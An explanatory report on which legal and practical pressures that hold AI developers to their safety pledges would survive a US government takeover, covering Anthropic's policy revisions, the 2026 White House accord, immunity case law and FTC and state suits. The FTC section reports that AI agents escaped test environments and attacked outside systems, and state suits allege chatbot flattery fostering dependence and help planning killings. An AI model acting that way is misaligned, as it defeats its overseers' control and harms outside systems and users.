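# Which pressures on AI safety pledges survive when a government takes over the developer

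## Safety pledges and what gives them force

A safety pledge is a developer's public promise about how it will test, secure, release or withhold its artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such pledges became common in 2023, when leading American companies made a joint set of them to the White House and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own detailed safety policy. Few laws require what developers promise, so a developer may break its pledge without breaking the law. Any force the pledge has comes from people who can impose consequences for breaking it, such as a regulator who calls a false claim deceptive, a shareholder who sues, an engineer who talks to a reporter, or a customer who leaves.

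A pressure on a safety pledge is anything that a person outside the management can use to make a developer keep the pledge or face consequences for breaking it. Most of these pressures developed around private companies. A government that took control of a developer, whether through binding orders or by buying it, would bring legal protections that no company has, and some of the pressures would stop working. How much the public would lose from a takeover therefore depends on how firmly the pledges bind developers today, which depends partly on their wording.

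### What the companies have promised

The best-known pledge by a single company is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework" for managing catastrophic risks. Its promises vary widely in strength, and the firm ones use the word "will". Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. It will keep a Responsible Scaling Officer to carry out the policy, and it will not use contracts to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. It will also maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

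Other passages only state an aim. Anthropic sets goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap but says these are "not hard commitments". It also lists measures the whole industry ought to take, including security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Most of the firm promises in Anthropic's policy concern procedure. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but does not assess substantive outcomes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and what happens to the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, need to approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already create. A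 Risk Report must get a full outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions.

Anthropic can easily change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Outsiders have no vote and get no notice period. Anthropic issued five versions between late February and early July 2026, and some changes strengthened oversight while others weakened it. In April it gave the Trust the power to demand outside review. Until July, everyone with regular clearance had to receive the uncensored Risk Reports, but now only at least 200 employees must.

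The largest change to Anthropic's policy came with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Until then Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if they did not. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that language disappeared. Anthropic's main argument for the change was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace. Its current policy keeps two narrower promises to delay. One applies if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model of the highest capability, and the delay lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The other applies if every competitor at that level has strong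 safeguards and Anthropic's are weaker. Anthropic decides whether either condition holds.

Anthropic's old promise was less binding than many people thought, according to Williams and Freund. A footnote had always let the company loosen its safeguards, at first only in an "extreme emergency" and later whenever a rival reached a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Even so, they expect that removing the promise will make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a visible breach would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also see a case for the change. The old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause, and they prefer candour to a promise that the company would not have kept. Eleven other companies have adopted similar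 frameworks, and Williams and Freund worry that some will use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs.

The episode suggests how little stops a developer from dropping such a pledge. Anthropic needed only a board decision and a new document to remove the pledge's most consequential sentence. The policy's change log describes version 3.0 in two sentences and refers readers elsewhere for the details. The consequence for Anthropic was a loss of trust among some of the people who had believed the promise.

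Joint pledges add other signatories, and sometimes a government as witness. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, this is stricter than what remains in Anthropic's own policy. In July 2026, five months after dropping its pause language, Anthropic still listed Seoul among the voluntary commitments it was "meeting and working towards". Whether the two positions conflict depends on where Anthropic sets its threshold for intolerable risk, which the Seoul commitments leave to each company.

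The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The heads of other large companies, Microsoft's Satya Nadella among them, attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, sets out its four layers:

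- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and that prevent them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of the four obliges a company to hold back a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that the accord states no consequence for a company that ignores it.

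In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the US committee that screens foreign investments for security risks examines the accord's wording. The official's job was to negotiate agreements that companies could not evade. The signers "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place, and the official argues that a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can ever show them to be false. The accord uses "will" for a lesser promise, to meet regularly about standards. One sentence is firmer, and anyone trying to hold a signatory to the accord would start with it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signers as writing that, whether or not anyone requires the controls, "each of our companies are committed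 to doing this".

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced deadlines for the companies (CNA, 2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the controls by 31 December. They "committed to" having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording is weaker for the board committee, the layer with authority over management, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by 31 January to review compliance. A Semafor report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting added "heft" to it. The dates help because they let an outsider see a missed promise without inside knowledge. But the December wording is the White House's account of what the companies agreed to, and a charge of deception against a company is much easier to build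 on its own words.

Pledges to a government also depend on that government's interest in them. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments whether they would keep them under the next president (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Only some said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. A takeover would strain the 2026 accord differently, because the White House would then be both making and receiving the promise.

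### The levers

The table describes each lever by who can use it, on what legal or practical basis, against whom, and with what consequence. It covers the five levers that companies face generally and the newer frontier AI laws, which apply to developers of the most capable models.

| Lever | Who can use it | Basis | Against whom | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, in some states consumers | Statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices | The company, sometimes its executives | Orders, penalties, refunds |
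| Shareholders and directors | Investors, board members | Securities law, directors' legal duties | The company, its directors and officers | Damages, settlements, new management |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, sometimes contractors | Laws that forbid retaliation for certain reports | The employer | Investigations, compensation for retaliation |
| The press | Reporters and their sources | Freedom of the press, leaks, public records | Anyone | Publicity |
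| Commercial reputation | Customers, staff, business partners | Contracts, freedom to go elsewhere | The company | Lost sales, lost staff |
| Frontier AI laws | Chiefly state attorneys general | Statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois | Large developers | Mainly civil penalties |

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* (2023) argued within days of the first White House commitments that the FTC could enforce these voluntary promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that by autumn 2026 the FTC had opened an investigation into several AI companies over possibly unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps to lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy. The official best placed to enforce consumer-protection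 law therefore already works closely with the White House, before any takeover.

Outside pressure can also work against a pledge. The signers of the accord promised to meet and agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over an alleged agreement to slow development.

### The test case

Suppose a developer promises outside testing before every release, releases a model that no outsider has tested, and then says it kept the promise. This promise is stricter than anything in the three pledges above. The accord's auditor checks a company's controls, Anthropic's required outside review covers its Risk Reports, and the Seoul signatories agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The simpler promise makes the breach indisputable, so the only open question is which pressures apply.

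All six would apply to a private company in the test case today, though with unequal force. The FTC and state attorneys general could allege deception, but they would have to show that the false claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their choice. Investors who bought shares on the strength of the claim could sue for their losses, and shareholders could sue directors who knew the truth. A frontier AI law would apply most directly if the promise were in a document that the law requires the developer to publish. Anthropic keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the same sentence could carry a penalty in the framework but not in the policy.

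All of these claims depend on someone finding out that the test never happened. Customers cannot tell from using a model whether it was tested. The people who know are employees and the testers whom the company passed over, so whistleblowers and the press have more influence in practice than on paper. Customers can act as soon as the story is out, without proving anything to a judge.

The legal claims here depend heavily on the false statement. If the developer had changed its policy the day before the release and announced the change honestly, the deception claims would lose most of their basis, and nearly all the pressure would have to come from the press and customers. Anthropic was honest about changing its pause commitment; it revised the text and explained why.

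### When the defendant is a government

Under sovereign immunity, nobody may sue a government without its consent. For example, if the US Postal Service loses an uninsured letter, the sender cannot sue for its value, no matter how careless the clerk was.

A waiver is a statute in which the government consents to be sued for stated claims and remedies. If a mail truck hits a parked car, the owner can sue because Congress, in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, accepted liability for the negligence of federal employees. The owner must first file a claim with the agency, a judge decides the case without a jury, and punitive damages are not available. The Act excludes some claims, including those for lost mail and those arising from misrepresentation or deceit. In the test case, if a federal agency ran the developer and falsely said that outsiders had tested the model, a claim for damages under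 the Act that rested on that statement would therefore fail.

Under intergovernmental immunity, a state may not regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. Maryland fined a Post Office driver for driving a mail truck without a state licence, and in *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction. By the same reasoning, a state's frontier AI law would apply to a federally run laboratory only with clear permission from Congress. Congress sometimes gives such permission, as when it required federal sites to follow state air-pollution rules.

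Neither immunity stops a newspaper from printing a story or a customer from cancelling a contract. A company also does not gain either immunity merely because the government owns some of its shares, as has been the case with the chip maker Intel since 2025.

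## What legal form the takeover takes

After a takeover, anyone suing over the test case would first have to work out whom to sue. If the developer is still a company, it has no sovereign immunity, however closely officials supervise it. If it has become part of the United States government, the suit needs a waiver of that immunity. Other arrangements fall between these two, and the table lists five forms of control from loosest to tightest.

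| Form of control | Real instance | Who the defendant is | Does immunity attach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders or contracts | GEO Group, which runs a federal detention centre | The company | No, but the company may have a defence for what the government lawfully told it to do |
| Minority stake or golden share | Intel, US Steel | The company | No |
| Conservatorship | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The company | Not to the company, but a statute shields the conservator from court orders and fines |
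| Government corporation | Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) | The corporation | Mostly not, if Congress has let people sue it |
| Agency or military programme | Manhattan Project | The United States | Yes, except where Congress has waived it |

### Orders and contracts

A government can direct a developer without owning any of it, by issuing binding orders or by becoming a customer whose contract dictates the work. The developer stays a private company, and people can still sue it, but it can argue that it only did what the government told it to do.

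A developer that follows a binding government order can have a statutory defence. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other work, and section 707 frees a company from damages and penalties for acts that result from obeying such an order. Suppose the president used the Act to demand immediate delivery of an untested model. The developer would have a good defence against a claim about the delivery, but a poor one against a claim that it had falsely announced outside testing, because the order did not require the false announcement.

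Encouragement from officials gives much less legal protection. Families of workers who died of Covid-19 sued Tyson Foods, which had kept its pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, open early in the pandemic. Tyson argued that it had acted at the federal government's direction. In 2021 a federal appeals court found that officials had encouraged the company to keep working but had not directed it. The court decided only that the case belonged in state court, but a developer that blamed a broken pledge on its voluntary agreement with the White House would face much the same objection.

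Contractors rely on a defence from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a company to redirect the Missouri River, and the company's dikes washed away almost 100 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the company owed the family nothing, because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

Some contractors called this "derivative sovereign immunity", as though they shared the government's own immunity. The Court rejected that reading in February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal* (text on FindLaw). GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado under a federal contract. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued over two of its policies. One required detainees to clean common areas without pay, under threat of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for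 jobs such as laundry. GEO replied that the government had authorised both policies. The trial judge found that GEO had developed them itself and that its contract did not require them.

GEO wanted to appeal before trial, as a defendant with true immunity could. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for seven justices, held that it had to wait because *Yearsley* gives a contractor a way to show that it acted lawfully but does not excuse it from trial. The other two justices agreed with the result, as FBT Gibbons' contractor briefing *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch* explains. Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) raises the possibility that courts will apply the same reasoning to other contractor defences.

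The difference between immunity and a defence matters for safety pledges because plaintiffs often learn the facts only after a lawsuit begins. A defendant with immunity can often end the case before handing over documents. A contractor with only a defence will usually have to produce them, and in the test case they would show whether any outsider had tested the model.

A contractor also loses its protection if it departs from the government's instructions. In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a marketing company sent recruiting text messages for the Navy. The Navy had approved messages only to people who had agreed to receive them, but Jose Gomez said he received one without agreeing. The Court held that the company could not claim the government's immunity if it had violated both federal law and the government's explicit instructions.

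Suppliers of military equipment have a separate defence, from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine helicopter co-pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the design of the escape hatch had trapped his son. The Court held that a supplier is not liable under state law for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition would give an AI developer a reason to tell the Pentagon what its own tests had found, although the findings might never become public.

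In the test case, a contractor could use these defences only if officials had told it to skip the outside testing. Even then, it would need to show that they had also lawfully authorised the false statement. A developer that cut the testing on its own initiative would be in GEO's position.

### Shares and golden shares

Having a government as a shareholder does not make a company immune from lawsuits. This rule dates from 1824, when Chief Justice John Marshall let the Bank of the United States sue a Georgia bank in which the state owned stock. He held that a government that becomes a partner in a trading company gives up its sovereign character in that company's business.

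In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of Intel, with no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It also promised to vote with Intel's directors on most questions. Customers with claims against Intel still sue the company, even though the government is a shareholder.

Larger stakes have not given companies immunity either. After General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US Treasury owned about 61% of the new company. In 2015 General Motors agreed to pay $900 million to settle criminal charges that it had hidden a deadly ignition-switch defect and misled customers about the safety of its cars. Much of that conduct took place while the Treasury still held shares, but prosecutors brought the case only after it had sold the last of them. The case is therefore weaker evidence of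 how willing a government would be to prosecute a company it still partly owned.

A golden share gives the government more control for less money. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share that lets it veto certain decisions, including some plant closures. Three months later, US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration threatened to use the veto, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. US Steel remained the defendant in any lawsuit over its actions.

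A golden share in an AI developer could give the president a veto over changes to its safety policy. The president could use it to stop the board from weakening a pledge or from adopting a stricter one. Outsiders could still sue the company over a broken promise, but would have little hope of forcing the president to use the veto.

### Conservatorship

In a conservatorship, the government runs a company that still has private owners. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders, came close to collapse in 2008. That July, Congress created a regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, that could take control of either company. In September the agency took control of both, acquiring the powers of their directors, officers and shareholders. Officials presented the arrangement as temporary, but it was still in place sixteen years later.

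Plaintiffs continue to sue Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac by name, and the takeover did not give either company sovereign immunity. But Congress barred courts from restraining the agency that serves as the companies' conservator in its use of that role's powers, and exempted it from penalties and fines in that role. In 2013 a federal judge relied on this statute to stop Chicago from enforcing a vacant-building ordinance against the agency.

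No existing law provides for a conservatorship of an AI developer, so Congress would have to write one. If Congress copied the 2008 provisions, a conservator could decide to release an untested model, and a judge probably could not delay the release. A state that tried to fine the developer would have to overcome the exemption from penalties. Claims for damages against the company would be more likely to succeed, so plaintiffs would mostly be seeking money after the harm had happened.

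### Government corporations

When Congress creates a corporation to run a business-like activity, it often gives the corporation the power to "sue and be sued" in its own name. By using those words, Congress consents to lawsuits against the corporation. Two Supreme Court cases define how far that consent goes.

In *FDIC v. Meyer* (1994), a federal agency had taken over a failing savings association and dismissed John Meyer, one of its managers. Meyer sued the agency for depriving him of his job without due process, and a jury awarded him $130,000. The Supreme Court agreed that the agency's sue-and-be-sued clause waived its immunity, but Meyer still lost because no law entitled him to damages from a federal agency for violating the Constitution. A plaintiff must therefore show both that Congress has waived the agency's immunity and that some law makes the agency liable. A later antitrust suit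 against the Postal Service failed on the second requirement because the Court held that the antitrust laws did not apply to the Postal Service.

*Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019) concerned the TVA, a federal corporation that sells electricity in seven states. TVA workers were raising a power line that had fallen into the Tennessee River when Gary Thacker's boat struck it, badly injuring him and killing his passenger. Thacker sued for negligence. The TVA argued that nobody could sue it over decisions that involved judgement, a protection that federal agencies have under the Federal Tort Claims Act.

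The Court unanimously rejected the argument. Congress had excluded the TVA from the Act, and when the TVA sells power, it does what private utilities do, so the law treats it like one. The justices left the TVA immune only if the activity is one that private parties don't carry out, such as making arrests or forcing landowners to sell, and a lawsuit of that type would gravely interfere with it.

A federal AI corporation would probably do both commercial and noncommercial work. Selling chatbot subscriptions is commercial, so under *Thacker* a customer could sue over it. Running cyber operations for the military is not commercial, and the corporation could argue that lawsuits would disrupt those operations. If the same model served both purposes, the parties would dispute which activity the claim concerned.

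Congress would also have to copy the TVA's exclusion from the Federal Tort Claims Act. Most government corporations fall under that Act, which bars people from using a sue-and-be-sued clause to bring the tort claims it covers, such as negligence. In the test case, a suit over the false statement would therefore probably fail against an ordinary government corporation, as it would against an agency. If the bill copied only the TVA's sue-and-be-sued clause, the public would have much less power to sue than the TVA's customers have.

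Government corporations also take on duties that private companies do not have. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the artist Michael Lebron arranged to display a large political work at New York's Pennsylvania Station, but Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to show it. Lebron sued under the First Amendment, which restricts only the government. Amtrak pointed to its founding statute, in which Congress declared that Amtrak was not a government agency.

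The Court held that Congress can take away Amtrak's sovereign immunity by declaring it private, but cannot use such a declaration to exempt a government-controlled body from the Constitution. A corporation counts as government for this purpose if Congress created it by special law to pursue government aims and the government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Lebron later lost his case when an appeals court found that Amtrak's advertising policy did not violate the First Amendment.

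Each part of that test is open to argument for an AI developer. If the government bought a majority of an existing company, the company could say that no special law had created it. The test also requires the government's control to be permanent. Caroline Herron, a consultant, claimed that Fannie Mae had ended her contract because she criticised its handling of a federal mortgage-relief programme. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected her constitutional claim because the government's control through the conservatorship was temporary. A similar conservatorship could leave an AI developer under government control but outside the Constitution's limits, while shielding the conservator's decisions from court orders.

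### Agencies and military programmes

The tightest form of control makes the developer part of the government. The best-known precedent is the Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran from 1942 to build the atomic bomb. In a lawsuit over such a programme, the defendant is the United States, and the plaintiff needs a waiver of sovereign immunity for each claim.

The main waiver of government immunity, the Federal Tort Claims Act, is poorly suited to safety decisions because it keeps immunity for choices that involve policy judgement, a protection the TVA could not use. The Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947, tested nuclear weapons in Nevada and assured people living downwind that they were safe. In 1984 a federal judge found the government negligent for failing to monitor the fallout and warn residents properly, and awarded damages to some of those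 who had developed cancer. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987, holding that decisions about how to run the tests and what to tell the public were policy judgements. Congress set up a compensation scheme in 1990. A decision to release an AI model without outside testing looks like the same sort of judgement.

If a military AI programme left a private developer's staff and laboratories in place under contract, the public might still have a company to sue. The US Army, for example, hired the chemical company DuPont to build and run its plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State. Decades later, people who blamed their illnesses on radiation from Hanford sued DuPont and the plant's next operator, General Electric. In 2008 an appeals court refused to let the companies use the government contractor defence, because Congress had made its own rules for nuclear accidents. The government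 had agreed to cover the companies' liability, so taxpayers bore the cost.

### Where the proposals stand

President Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading AI developers but not buying shares in them. When TIME's reporters asked why the government had not done so, as it had with Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). He had already said in June that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make them "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

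In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pitched Trump on handing over shares, NOTUS reported in *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. By July 2026 he was proposing that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to a public fund, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI was reportedly seeking by the autumn, 5% of the company would be worth $70 billion. Stan noted that Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

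Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further, with a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, paid in stock to a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) contrasts this with Trump's voluntary deals. If the shares carried votes, the fund could have a large say in choosing directors. The developers would still be companies without sovereign immunity, unless Congress legislated otherwise.

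Some proposals take the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) as a model. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes calls for the government to help manage computing capacity, electricity, data and AI models for national defence. Some advocates would give citizens non-voting shares, and others would give the government golden shares with a veto when public safety is at risk. Non-voting shares would give citizens money but no control, whereas a golden share could be almost worthless as an investment and still let the government stop a release.

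The government already has a large portfolio. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and opposes the purchases. The CBS title overstates what the government owns, because when Cato published *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, 15 of the 41 deals had closed, four had closed in part and 22 had only been announced. Other trackers count differently. Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by late July, including those of the government's overseas development bank, which Cato leaves out. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* put the total at 43.

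The legal basis for these stakes is uncertain. None of the laws that the administration has cited expressly allows it to buy shares in private companies, according to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation*. Congress explicitly gave that power in the 2008 bank rescue and the 2020 pandemic relief act, but rejected it when writing the 2022 law that funds chip factories. A Senate defence bill would let the Pentagon buy stakes through 2037, but only in suppliers of minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries. A challenger could therefore argue that an Intel-style deal with OpenAI lacked legal authority, but would need standing to sue.

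If the government took a small stake, the developer could still be sued, but officials might be less willing to act against it. Axios points out that the government would gain financially from helping these companies grow. But in Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40*, Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, calls the stakes in the AI supply chain a possible "point of leverage" for a president who wants to regulate the industry. Whether a stake helped or harmed safety pledges would depend heavily on who was president.

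Some AI governance researchers think a change of ownership is less likely than "soft nationalization", in which the government gains control step by step through security rules, limits on customers, contracts and oversight of laboratories. They argue that officials mainly want control over uses that affect national security, such as cyber attacks and weapons design, and can get it without buying the developers. Buying them would also be hard, because several belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars that have built their plans around AI. If these researchers are right, members of the public who sue will mostly face private defendants who can cite a growing number of government orders, and the contractor defences will matter more than sovereign immunity.

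Critics reply that these obstacles would shrink if officials became frightened enough of advanced AI. The researchers answer that this would take years and that officials would try milder measures first. The mortgage crisis suggests that the takeover itself can be quick. At the end of July 2008, the president signed the law that allowed the government to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the government controlled both companies less than six weeks later.

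## Consumer-protection suits

Consumer-protection law is the most direct legal answer to a false safety claim because a regulator can act on the falsehood itself, before anyone gets hurt. The main federal rule is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC can enforce it, but every state has a similar statute.

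### How a broken promise becomes a deceptive practice

Since 1983 the FTC has used a three-part test for deception. The company must have made a claim or left out something important, the claim or omission must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use a product. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money.

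The FTC's 2014 case against TRUSTe closely resembles one over a broken testing pledge. TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites and said it rechecked each site every year. The FTC found more than 1,000 instances in which it had not. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to stop misdescribing its checks.

In the test case, the developer makes the representation when it says that it kept its promise. The statement is false, and because it is specific and about the past, a reasonable customer would have no cause to doubt it. The parties would mostly argue about whether the statement was material. The FTC presumes that a company's express claims matter to customers. The developer could reply that people choose a chatbot for its price and answers, not because an outsider checked whether the model could help build a weapon. That reply is more convincing when the customer is a student writing essays than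 when it is a hospital, which may ask about outside testing before it signs a contract. The reply would be weaker still if the developer had put the claim in its sales material.

Most real pledges would be harder to enforce than this one. Nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to release models "responsibly". The FTC would have similar trouble with the word "should" in the White House accord.

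A developer that drops a pledge openly is much safer from these suits, though perhaps not completely. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised never to share its customers' details. It then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out details it had collected under the old one. In 2004 the FTC called this unfair, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned. Customers who paid for a year's subscription because of a testing pledge could make a similar complaint if the developer dropped the pledge halfway through the year. The analogy is loose, because the developer would not have misused anything they had given it.

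### What the FTC can order, and when it can fine

The FTC can order a company to stop a deceptive practice, usually for twenty years, or ask a federal court for an injunction. Its orders have to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court threw out an order that told LabMD, a medical testing laboratory, to keep its data reasonably secure, because a judge could not tell what would count as obeying. An order not to claim that outsiders had tested a model unless they had would probably be specific enough, but an order to test models adequately might not be.

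An order can also require a company to delete its models. Everalbum, a photo app, misled users about its use of facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement with the FTC, it agreed to delete the models it had built from their photos.

Getting money is harder because the Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC could not use its main injunction power to recover money for consumers. The ruling undid a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, in which it must first win an order through its own proceedings and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A developer that knew no outsider had tested its model would have little defense on that point.

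The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It can seek penalties, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025, if the company breaks an existing order or knowingly breaks an FTC rule, but no FTC rule specifically covers claims about testing AI models. It can also seek penalties if the company knew that the FTC had already ruled the same practice deceptive in a contested case. The FTC sends companies notices of such rulings so that they cannot plead ignorance, and in 2023 it sent almost 700 companies notices about unsubstantiated product claims. A developer that had received a similar notice might be fined for a first deception.

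A company can face much larger penalties once it is under an FTC order. Facebook accepted an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of misleading users about their privacy, and paid no fine. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it had been investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that their AI agents had escaped from test environments and attacked outside systems.

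On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that each ran to more than 50 pages and demanded documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The marketing documents matter because a deception case compares what a company told its customers with what it did. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that a spokesperson confirmed the agency was looking for potential consumer-protection violations.

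On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation also covers METR, an independent research group that both companies had used to analyse their incidents. As of early November the FTC had accused neither developer of breaking the law. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning is only weak evidence that the investigation is changing how Anthropic behaves.

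### The states against OpenAI

State attorneys general have gone further. On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts, according to Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, explains that the states filed separately because they want local juries to hear the cases. He uses Arizona's claims as a guide to the theories behind the suits:

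- OpenAI made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and its app-store ratings.
- It hid design tricks, such as flattery and a humanlike manner, that make users dependent on ChatGPT.
- It unfairly sold a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing or age checks.
- It unfairly offered unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice.
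- It failed to secure its test environments, and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI meets specific safeguards. Arkansas asks for $10,000 per violation and a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). If a court counted each of 100,000 misled users as a separate violation, penalties at that rate would reach $1 billion. Unlike the FTC, the states can seek civil penalties for a first offence.

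Florida had sued earlier, on 1 June 2026, bringing ten claims against OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally and seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). On 28 September, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Of all the requests to the courts, this comes closest to enforcing a promise of outside testing, although Florida is asking the court to impose an outside check rather than enforce OpenAI's own promise.

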